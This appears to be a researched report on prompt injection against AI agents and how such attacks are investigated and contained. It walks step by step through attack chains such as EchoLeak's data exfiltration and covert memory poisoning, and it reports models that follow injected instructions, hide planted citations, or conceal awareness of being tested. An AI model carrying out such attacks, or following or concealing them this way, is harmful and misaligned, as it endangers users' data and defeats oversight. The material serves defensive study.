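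Malware scanners search files for harmful code, and an injection usually contains none. Zenity Labs demonstrated a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Notebookcheck lists the affected browser agents as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the user asked for an inbox summary. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the agent then leaked the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and let the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The Alliance writes that a web gateway would rate the email that started the attack as benign "because for a human reader it is". CTech reports another demonstration in which a calendar invitation gave Zenity access to local files and a password manager through Comet. Zenity sells protection for agents and had announced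 $125 million in new funding that week, so it had reason to choose dramatic examples.

A scanner that looks for malicious code cannot detect an injection that contains no code, however strict its settings. If the injection causes an agent to download a malicious program, however, the scanner may catch the download, because it is designed to detect such programs.

Some failures that people blame on the limits of traditional controls happen because the controls were not applied. *Prompt Injection 2.0* describes a flaw in the chatbot service DeepSeek, in which a prompt made the model produce a script that the website then ran in the user's browser. According to the paper, the usual protections against cross-site scripting check what users type but treat the model's output as trusted. However, a website can encode a model's output just as it encodes a visitor's comment.

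### EchoLeak, control by control

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it from public information in *EchoLeak*.

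The attack started with a plain-text email with no attachment, which Reddy and Gujral assume spam and malware filters would deliver. Microsoft's injection detector would probably have flagged an open demand that Copilot ignore its instructions. The attacker instead worded the email as a routine business request to the human recipient, and it got past the detector.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email together with internal documents. The access check passed because the employee had permission to read them all. The injected instructions led the model to put confidential details into a web address and include that address in its answer.

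Copilot's output filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites. It recognised the most common way of writing a link but missed an alternative notation in the same formatting language. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker had the model present the address as an image, which the application loads automatically.

The last barrier was the content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load material. The list excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser sent a request to that service, as the policy allowed, and the service passed it on to the attacker with the confidential details inside. The employee saw what looked like a broken image.

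| Control | What it checked | Why the attack passed | Failed or too loose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | Harmful code | The email was plain text | Failed, with nothing to find |
| Injection detector | Signs of an injection | The email read like office correspondence | Failed, and a stricter setting would flag real correspondence |
| Access rights | The employee's permissions | The employee had them | Worked as designed, but Copilot mixed outside mail with internal files |
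| Link removal | Links in the usual notation | The link used a different one | Incomplete |
| Content security policy | The domain of each image | An approved service forwarded the request | Too loose |

The link filter and the content security policy had familiar weaknesses. A formatting language has a fixed grammar, so a developer can list every way to write a link, which nobody can do for the ways to phrase a request. Web developers also know the danger of a trusted server that fetches any address it receives, which OWASP lists among its web risks as server-side request forgery. If the policy had not approved that service, the automatic leak would have failed even though the attacker had completely fooled the model.

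Reddy and Gujral reach a similar result in a table of possible defences. They expect a strict content security policy, a list of approved addresses or a human approval step to stop the automatic leak. They don't expect labels on outside text, rules for the output format or monitoring of outgoing traffic for personal data to stop it. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments, so these are predictions. But the predictions make EchoLeak a poor example of network boundaries failing in principle, since the controls that examined language failed, while the one that examined addresses had a gap.

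Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### Four findings from July 2026

Over about ten days in July 2026, four teams published research on weaknesses in AI agents and the models behind them. The findings have less in common than Constantin (2026) suggested in *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web that presented them as four attacks with the same underlying flaw.

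Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could start tasks in Claude for Chrome. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic had tightened the product in May after ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that let a rogue extension give Claude any instruction. After that, outside code could request only nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says the change limited "what could be asked, but not who could ask it". Claude for Chrome starts such a task when it registers a click on a certain button, without checking whether a person or a script made the click.

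This is a confused deputy problem, but hardly prompt injection, because the attacker supplies no text and the model follows a prompt that Anthropic wrote. The control was missing, and Manifold says one line of code would add it. Manifold rates the severity at 7.7 in the default mode, where the user still has to approve the task, and at 9.6 for users who have turned on "Act without asking". Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. The Hacker News unpacked the version current in mid-July, eight releases later, and confirmed that the check was still missing. Manifold demonstrated that a script can start the task, but did not show that the attacker receives the user's mail.

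A different team planted false memories in an AI agent by email. RT en Español's *¿Está su asistente de IA de su lado?* (2026), a Russian state outlet's retelling of The Next Web's article, says that the researchers' messages passed the spam filters and that in more than half of cases the agent stored the attacker's instructions without telling the user.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured this class of attack the same month. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its visible reply did not reveal this, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback, but could practise beforehand on a locally built agent. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent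 built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6.

Access rights were little help because an agent with a memory needs permission to write to it. That permission was arguably too loose, since the system could ask the user to confirm each new memory, but users would then face constant requests. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users rarely look at the agent's tool calls or stored files. That seems realistic for most people, though a careful user might notice the attack.

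RT en Español reports that Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues from the security company Semgrep corrupted an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, in an hour and for less than $100. Ten bad training examples were enough to make it write code with hidden weaknesses. The team poisoned the model's training data and did not attack an agent's permissions. This is not prompt injection, because the attack works without untrusted text reaching the model's context later.

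Connectors link an assistant to services such as Slack or Dropbox, and companies often review them before allowing employees to use them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 of them, or 37 per cent, changed. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete data. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which influence when a model uses a tool. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number of its tools that could change data rose from 3 to 10.

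PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. Its figures include harmless updates, and it doesn't link any of the changes to an attack. But the figures show how a sound access decision can become too permissive even if the company using the connector never revises it. If approval covers whatever a connector offers in future, a reviewer who approved a read-only tool in May may have given an agent the right to delete files when the connector adds that feature in June.

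### Attempts and victims

EchoLeak, the Comet takeover, PleaseFix and the July attacks on Claude for Chrome and on agents' memories are all demonstrations by researchers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" means that the product was in commercial use, not that anything was stolen. Demonstrations show that an attack was possible on a given date, but not how often anyone tries it.

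Counts of real activity are also incomplete. An injection causes harm only if it reaches an agent, the agent obeys it, and the remaining controls allow the action. Google's count covers malicious injections on public web pages, whether or not an agent ever read them. OWASP's data covers only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Neither source gives the share of injections that succeed, and dividing one figure by the other would not give it either, because they cover different systems and periods. *Prompt Injection 2.0*, whose authors work for a company that sells defences, acknowledges that few studies have examined how often attacks combining injection with older exploits succeed in the wild.

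There are signs that attempts will increase. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Alibaba Cloud's messages to coding agents also reached at least one real user, although the sender was a legitimate company and no agent is known to have complied.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an older kind of attack. A password thief may log in from an unfamiliar country, but if someone had used EchoLeak before May 2025, the employee's permissions would have been valid and the browser would have contacted an approved Microsoft address. Microsoft was in the best position to search for traces and reported none, which is some evidence that no one used it. A company that connects an agent to its own email may have to do that search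 itself, using records in which an attack would look like an employee reading a file and sending a message.

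## Why is it hard to find out what went wrong and repair it?

When a conventional program fails, a programmer usually starts by reproducing the failure. For the login form that let an attacker in without a password, the programmer enters the same hostile name and gets in too. The programmer then traces the error from the request to the function that handled it, and on to the line that pastes a visitor's text into the database query. They replace that line with a parameterised query and enter the hostile name again to confirm that the login now fails. They also add the name to the automatic tests that run before every release, so nobody can reintroduce the fault unnoticed.

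With a language model, every one of these steps becomes less reliable.

### Making it fail again

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and most applications pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same context can therefore lead to a harmful tool call in one run and a harmless reply in the next. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their jailbreak attacks, many individual results changed in this way.

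Suppose an injection works in 5 per cent of runs, independently each time. An investigator who replays it *n* times has a 0.95^*n* chance of never seeing it work. To bring that chance below 5 per cent,

0.95^*n* < 0.05, which gives *n* = 59

The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. If an injection works in 5 per cent of runs and the repair does nothing, ten replays will all look clean about 60 per cent of the time. It takes 59 replays to bring the chance of an all-clean result below 5 per cent, or 299 if the injection works in 1 per cent of runs.

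Investigators who run the model themselves can make a replay repeatable by always choosing the most probable token, but the result may not match the original run, in which tokens were chosen partly at random. The replay also needs the same context as the original run. By the time someone complains, the web page may have changed, and the inbox and the agent's memory may contain new material.

### What the log leaves out

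Many agents keep a trajectory log, a step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did. The log might show that an agent read twelve emails, opened a contract and sent a message, but not which email led to the message. In an ordinary program, a programmer can read the condition that decides whether a message is sent. An agent's decision comes from a calculation over the whole context, and the log contains only the result.

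*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) works through an example in GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches a question and writes a report. A user complained that a report on whether Nvidia's share price was going up contained incorrect information, although the other reports were fine. The application had used web pages and a knowledge base (a stored collection of documents), so the analyst had to consider three possible causes: the model had made something up, someone had manipulated the web pages, or someone had planted a false document in the knowledge base.

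The log contained the question, the research plan, the web page addresses and the requests to the model's provider. According to Cai and colleagues, this was enough to rule out everything except the knowledge base. But the analyst still needed to find the compromise entry point, the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application. If the application had logged the details of that call, the analyst could tell the user which of several hundred documents to delete. Otherwise, the analyst could at least tell the developers where to add a logging statement.

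The log did not record individual function calls, so the analyst turned to the source code, where an automatic analysis found 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. Matching the log's messages to the code that printed them eliminated some calls on irrelevant paths, but 1,518 remained. Checking them would take 25 hours, even at an optimistic one minute each. The call that brought in the content was `loader.load()`, which does not show where it reads from. The analyst had to trace the variable `loader` back to its definition, look up each type of object it could stand for, and use the name of the surrounding function as a clue to work out that the call read from the knowledge base.

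Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin that lets an analyst search by purpose instead. It needs labels for the functions that deal with external sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. Between 2.4 and 8.9 per cent of an application's functions received a label. Origin follows data from every call through the program's variables and uses the labels to group functions by purpose, such as recalling stored material, assembling prompts or taking action. The analyst can then search for places where stored material could flow into a prompt and from there into an action.

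In the GPT-Researcher incident, that question reduced the map of the program's data from 7,284 points to 2,213. A second question, about two variables, left four possible paths and one entry point. Origin led to the right entry point in all eight incidents the researchers investigated, across five applications. They also tried three existing code analysers and gave them the entry point and the harmful effect in advance. Two could not trace the path between them in any incident, and the third traced part of it in one incident.

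The researchers applied Origin themselves, to incidents for which they had the correct answer, so an outside analyst might do less well. Origin also covers only predefined workflows, in which the application's code decides the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues say that most existing applications work this way. In an agent such as OpenClaw, the model picks the next tool during the run, so the code alone cannot show which tool brought in the malicious text. Origin did handle one programming agent whose model picks tools in a loop, because the malicious text entered before the loop began and the harm came after it ended.

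### Opaque software and opaque models

All 1,518 candidates were function calls in ordinary code, not parts of the language model, and the analyst had trouble telling them apart because the application had not logged them. One extra line before `loader.load()` recording the file's name would have narrowed the search to the documents loaded for that task. Developers often leave such lines out because they can't predict which calls will matter, and logging everything slows an application down and raises privacy problems. Better record-keeping can overcome these obstacles.

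Better records would not make the model itself understandable. Its maker has all the weights and could save every number the model calculates during a run. But no single weight makes the model follow instructions in an email, and the weights that together cause this are also needed for its useful work, so an engineer cannot find the faulty part and replace it.

An incident in Quivr, a conversational assistant that Cai and colleagues also studied, involved both problems. The application saved an attacker's chat message to its memory and retrieved it in a later chat with a different person. The analyst traced the two conversations separately and connected them through the database table they shared. This showed how the message reached the model, but not why the model acted on it.

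### Tracing an output to the text that caused it

Investigators can often find out which passage in the context led to an output, even if they don't understand the model's weights. They can remove a passage and measure how much less likely the output becomes, or give the model one passage at a time and see which one produces the output. The first test can miss an injection that the attacker planted twice, because removing one copy changes little while the other still works. The second can miss an attack that needs two passages together, because neither produces the output alone.

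The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with both cases. It imagines adding the passages to the context one by one, in every possible order:

score of a passage = average over all orders of (probability of the output just after adding the passage − probability just before)

Suppose that passages A and B are malicious, passage C is harmless, and the output is either certain or impossible.

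| | Remove one passage from the full context | Use one passage alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, when either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, when the attack needs both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C, in both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a context contains two malicious passages, A and B, and an investigator tests its passages by adding them one at a time. If either malicious passage is enough for the attack to succeed, adding A makes a difference only when it comes before B, which happens in half of the possible orders. If the attack needs both, adding A makes a difference only when it comes after B. The Shapley value averages A's effect over all orders, so it identifies A in both cases, but a long document has too many orders to try them all. Even an estimate from 20 random orders took 71 minutes per output on contexts averaging about 18,000 words.

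*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to about 11 minutes by searching in groups. To find five passages among 200, it starts with groups of about 20 passages and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves, repeating until each group is a single passage. It also combines the Shapley estimate with the two simpler tests, because each works best in different situations.

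*AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), is faster because it uses attention weights, which the model calculates anyway. As a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that sets how strongly that token influences the calculation. AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage, because most tokens carry little information about the passage's importance. When several passages push the model towards the same output, they split the attention between them, so each looks less important than it is. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40 per cent of the passages.

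The researchers compared the two tools on long texts into which an attacker had inserted the same instruction five times. Each tool identified the five most influential passages, each about 100 words long. Precision is the share of the identified passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of the malicious passages that the tool identified.

| Task | TracLLM: precision | TracLLM: recall | TracLLM: time | AttnTrace: precision | AttnTrace: recall | AttnTrace: time |
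|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 94% | 77% | 404 s | 99% | 81% | 22 s |
| Questions about stories | 96% | 84% | 645 s | 96% | 85% | 44 s |
| Summaries of meetings | 98% | 77% | 359 s | 99% | 78% | 19 s |

The recall figures understate how well the tools performed. The tools could name only five passages, and there were often more than five malicious ones because an instruction can straddle two passages. With three injections instead of five, AttnTrace's recall on the first task rose to 93 per cent, but its precision fell to 69 per cent because it still named five passages. It would name five even if there had been no attack. The tools rank passages by influence, so a person or a detector has to judge whether an influential passage is malicious.

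Attention weights are not available for closed models such as GPT-5, so AttnTrace used a small open Llama model as a stand-in. It gave Llama the same context and GPT-5's output, then traced the output as if Llama had written it. Removing the five passages AttnTrace identified cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 from 60 per cent to zero. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an online research paper containing a hidden instruction to AI reviewers and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction highest.

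Llama evidently works well as a stand-in for GPT-5 when the aim is to find the text that led to an output. But this method identifies the passage that would make Llama likely to write that output, which reveals little about the computation inside GPT-5. AttnTrace also reports that its method withstood an adaptive attack designed by the method's own developers. Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to wait until outsiders have tried to break it.

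### Locating an injection without the output

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches the document for the injection without using the model's output. It cuts the document into segments wherever neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning. It then looks for the shortest opening stretch that a detector flags, so the last segment probably contains an injected instruction. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the rest. Finally, it checks the text that followed each instruction, because attackers often supply data for their task as well. A segment probably doesn't belong if it makes the rest of the document harder for a small language model to predict.

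Injections are much easier to locate by searching stretches of text than by checking each segment alone, since a fragment of an instruction may look harmless. The detector missed 63 per cent of malicious segments when it examined them one at a time. In one test, the attacker split an injection across three of a product's ten reviews. Checking each review separately missed 32 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the others, while PromptLocate missed 2 per cent and wrongly flagged 1 per cent. A shop could then trace the flagged reviews to the accounts that posted them.

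On the AgentDojo benchmark, deleting the text that PromptLocate found cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 65 to 0 per cent in banking tasks and from 92 to 5 per cent in Slack tasks. A search took about 11 seconds on a modest graphics processor.

PromptLocate runs only after a person or a detector has determined that a document contains an injection. Jia and colleagues tested it against eight adaptive attacks designed to confuse the search, and it still found most of the injected text. But they acknowledge that if a detector has to start the search, an attack that evades the detector also evades the search. PromptLocate uses an adapted version of DataSentinel, the detector that Nasr and colleagues defeated in every case they tested. PromptLocate is also designed to find instructions, so it would not help if the attacker had planted only a false fact, as in the GPT-Researcher incident.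 TracLLM and AttnTrace can trace false facts because they start from the output.

### Records that an investigation needs

TracLLM and AttnTrace need both the output and the text that the model received. A trajectory log that lists only web page addresses is not enough, because the pages may have changed. To make agents easier to audit, developers could save the full context before each consequential tool call, along with the origin of every passage. Cai and colleagues propose a narrower approach that requires less logging. Once an analyst has found an entry point, developers log the details of that particular call, which makes the next incident of the same kind easier to diagnose but doesn't help with the first.

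Keeping full records also creates a security risk. An email assistant's context contains its owner's correspondence, so a complete archive would be a second copy of the company's most sensitive material for thieves to target. But if a log does not record where each passage came from, it may show only that the agent acted with its owner's rights, which is the problem the Australian Signals Directorate warned about.

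When the text alone doesn't explain why a model followed an injected instruction, a customer who rents the model through the internet cannot inspect its internal activity and must depend on the company that made it to investigate. Ball and colleagues were discussing filtering when they argued for giving auditors access to a model's weights, but their argument applies at least as well here.

### Asking the model for its reasons

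An investigator who asks the model why it acted may get a misleading answer, because the model produces it from a context that may still contain the injection. In their TracLLM paper, Wang, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite the passages that supported its answers, in tests where an attacker had planted false information. On one set of questions, 88 per cent of the passages it cited were planted, but this fell to 50 per cent when the attacker added a request not to cite them. On another set, the figure fell from 77 to 37 per cent. They concluded that a model's own citations may be unreliable for forensic work.

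Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a record made before the harm. This record is useful evidence, but the reasoning in it may not be what caused the action. For example, models trained with RETA sometimes reasoned correctly and then followed the injected instructions anyway.

The written reasoning may also be getting less complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic and others are increasingly concerned that more of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its output. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

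Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, as Ye and colleagues did for role tags. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to forensically investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems behaved in unwanted ways, and to find their root causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

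One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic train two language models together. One writes a description of a list of numbers taken from inside the model under study, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

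A tool like this might show whether an agent recognised an email as an attack before complying with it. The agent's developers would then know whether to work on recognising attacks or on resisting them. But the tool is trained for accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so a fluent description can still be wrong. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

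### Repair by retraining

Once a model's maker learns of an attack that works, it can train the model on examples of that attack. Makers also search for examples themselves by running an automated attacker against the model, and they train the model to resist every injection that succeeds. One would expect a larger collection of examples to give better protection.

In November 2026, Zorz (2026) reported a result that seemed to contradict this in the Help Net Security article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. In the underlying study, *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small Qwen and Llama models on 560 tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132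 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In one, the model learned to copy what it had done in clean runs of the same task. In the other, it tried the task itself and received a reward:

reward = (1 if it completed the user's task, otherwise 0) × (1 if it did not carry out the attacker's task, otherwise 0)

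They tested the trained agents with three attacks not used in the training. The table shows each agent's worst result from the three attacks, out of 40 cases, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack. Before the training, Qwen completed 61.9 per cent of the ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2 per cent.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer collection: hijacked | PISmith collection: hijacked | RL-Hammer collection: ordinary tasks | PISmith collection: ordinary tasks |
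|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rewarded | 11 | 19 | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, copying | 6 | 5 | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, rewarded | 10 | 11 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama, copying | 6 | 8 | 15.5% | 16.5% |

This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Only the first row shows a large difference, and with 40 cases even that could be due to chance. On Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7 per cent larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671), so those rows reveal little about the effect of size. The collections also came from different programs, so they differed in more than size. "Easier to hijack" means easier than an agent trained on the other collection, not easier than an untrained one. The experiment does show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, as He and colleagues say themselves.

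Their explanation is plausible. An attack program can keep earning its reward by rewording one successful trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, which leaves the agent unprepared for other tricks. RETA's reward for new strategies addresses the same problem. RL-Hammer and PISmith also include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The researchers used a language model to sort the attacks by strategy, then rated how well the strategies found so far could explain a set of attacks that neither program had produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1 on Qwen, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

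The side effects are clearer than the effect of size. All eight agents completed fewer ordinary tasks than before training. Llama trained by copying did worst, falling from 39 of the 97 tasks to 15 or 16. He et al. suggest that models trained this way may learn to stop whenever they meet text that sounds like a command. The reward method has a related flaw, because an agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker. The agent therefore cannot learn from the score what to correct.

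PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, also rewards new strategies, and it trains the agent with feedback on individual tokens. Zorz reports that the resulting Qwen agent completed 65.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original. On the three models tested against attackers who revised their injections over about 250 attempts, the attacks succeeded in at most 10 per cent of the 40 cases. Retraining can therefore work without making an agent complete fewer ordinary tasks. But it changes weights that the model uses for everything, so the model's maker has to retest it on ordinary work as well as on attacks. The customer who suffered the attack usually cannot retrain the model and has to wait for a new version.

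### Numbered vulnerabilities

Software companies track security flaws by CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each number identifies a particular flaw, usually in a particular product, so that vendors, customers and security researchers know they are discussing the same one. Injection flaws also get CVE numbers. EchoLeak has one, and Cai and colleagues cite others for the coding tool Cursor and two more AI products, 5ire and Neuron.

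Patching works well for flaws in the software around a model. A vendor can remove an unsafe address from an approved list or add a missing confirmation step, then announce which version contains the repair. Patching is a poor fit for a model's tendency to follow instructions in data. That tendency affects every product built on the model, and updates may reduce it without ever eliminating it. When a vendor marks an injection flaw as fixed, customers can conclude that the vendor has tried to close the reported route, but a different wording or route might still work.

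Even the reported route can be hard to close, as Perplexity found with its Comet browser.

### Is it enough to find the text and block the action?

A company recovering from an attack may not need to know why the model followed the attacker's instructions. If it can find the malicious document, delete it and block the action the attacker used, it has dealt with that attack. Cai and colleagues take this approach, observing that the code in these incidents lacks a check where untrusted material enters, rather than containing an ordinary bug such as a wrong condition. A programmer can add that check without examining the model's internals.

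The tracing tests support this argument, since deleting the located text nearly always stopped the attacks, including those on closed models whose internals the researchers could not see. Blocking the action can be more durable than deleting the text because it doesn't depend on the attack's wording. For instance, removing one service from Copilot's approved list would have stopped EchoLeak's automatic leak.

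For many incidents, then, the model's opacity is less of an obstacle than it first appears. It matters more when users need the same action that caused the harm. An email assistant has to send emails, so its owner can delete one malicious message but cannot block sending, and the next attacker only has to find a new wording. To judge how likely that is, the owner would need to know why the model obeyed, which a list of influential passages does not explain.

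Deleting the injected text cannot take back anything the agent has already sent, and it may not remove every copy. Some applications store summaries of past conversations in memory. A summary can preserve an attacker's instruction in different words, so a search for the original text would not find it.

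## Which conventional controls still work, and at what cost?

Conventional controls that govern an agent's tool calls have done much better in tests than controls that look for hostile text. A developer can list all of an agent's tools, but not every way to word an injection. Each tool call also has a fixed format, with the tool's name and arguments such as a recipient or an amount, so ordinary code can check it. The controls on tool calls also block work that users want, and most of them need someone to write rules.

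### Rules from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues trace the current designs to computer security research of the 1970s. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a fixed policy before the action takes effect. The monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder published a set of principles that included least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the rights its present task needs.

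A developer can put a reference monitor between a language model and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, the monitor either runs it or blocks it. An injection cannot change the monitor's code, even if it changes what the model requests. The model itself cannot serve as the monitor, because nobody can verify it and any text it reads may influence it.

The monitor still needs a policy, and K. J. Biba published a suitable one in 1977. When a program reads unreliable data, its integrity rating drops to that of the data, and a program may not change anything rated higher than itself. David C passes on much the same idea, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

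### An agent that loses the right to pay

Suppose Lena runs a small firm and has an agent that can read her email and make payments from her bank account. The application labels Lena's requests as trusted and email from outside the firm as untrusted. It also keeps a label for the agent's whole context:

label of the context = trusted if every text in it is trusted, otherwise untrusted

The monitor allows a payment only while the context is trusted. On Monday, Lena asks the agent for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains an injection from a thief. On Tuesday, she asks the agent to pay a bill her plumber emailed.

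| | Monday: "Summarise today's email" | Tuesday: "Pay the plumber's bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Context after Lena's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Context after the agent reads the email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Tool call the model requests | Pay £900 to the thief | Pay £180 to the plumber |
| Monitor's decision | Refused | Refused |
| Result | Attack stopped | Bill unpaid |

The monitor stops the theft without checking the email's wording, so the thief can't get past it by rewriting the email. It also blocks the plumber's legitimate bill, because the bill has the same label as the thief's email.

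Labels can protect secrets too. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, the monitor lets only Ben and Cho, who may read both, receive a summary of the two. Tracking labels like this is called information-flow control.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured how a monitor affects security and task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o. Without a monitor, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and adding one reduced that number to zero. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack. FIDES is the researchers' design, intended to recover some of the tasks lost to monitoring.

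| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no monitor | Ordinary agent with monitor | FIDES with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the ordinary agent loses the right to make payments as soon as it opens the file. The travel tasks don't have this problem because the policy lets the agent use many travel tools in an untrusted context, as long as no confidential information leaks.

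Zero successful injections means that no attack violated the policy. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted some successes, which Costa and colleagues discounted because the monitor had blocked the tool call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only altered some text. They also had an advantage that a company would not have, because they labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore could not miss an attack in the test.

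### Keeping the email out of the context

FIDES avoids some of the loss by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model's context stays trusted, and it can still use the name as an argument in a later tool call. If Lena asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can do so without reading them.

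The policy can then set a separate rule for each argument. For a message, it might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted content. For the plumber's bill, it could require an account from Lena's saved payees and let the amount come from the email. Lena would want an upper limit on the amount, since whoever wrote the email would control it.

Sometimes the next step depends on what an email contains. FIDES can pass the email to a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools, and restrict its answer to a fixed set of choices. To check whether the email contains a meeting request, for example, the planning model might allow only "yes" or "no". An injection can make that answer wrong, but the answer can't carry an instruction. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is one bit for "yes" or "no".

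Averaged over the four groups of tasks, FIDES with the monitor completed 50 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the ordinary agent with the monitor and 84 per cent for the ordinary agent without it. The tested version did not include the restricted answers, so these figures don't show how much work those answers could recover. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

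### CaMeL, step by step

The quarantined model comes from an earlier proposal, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The proposal pairs it with a privileged model, which plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An injection in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

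Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by keeping a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
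2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line, fetches the email and tags it with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and tags the result as derived from the email.
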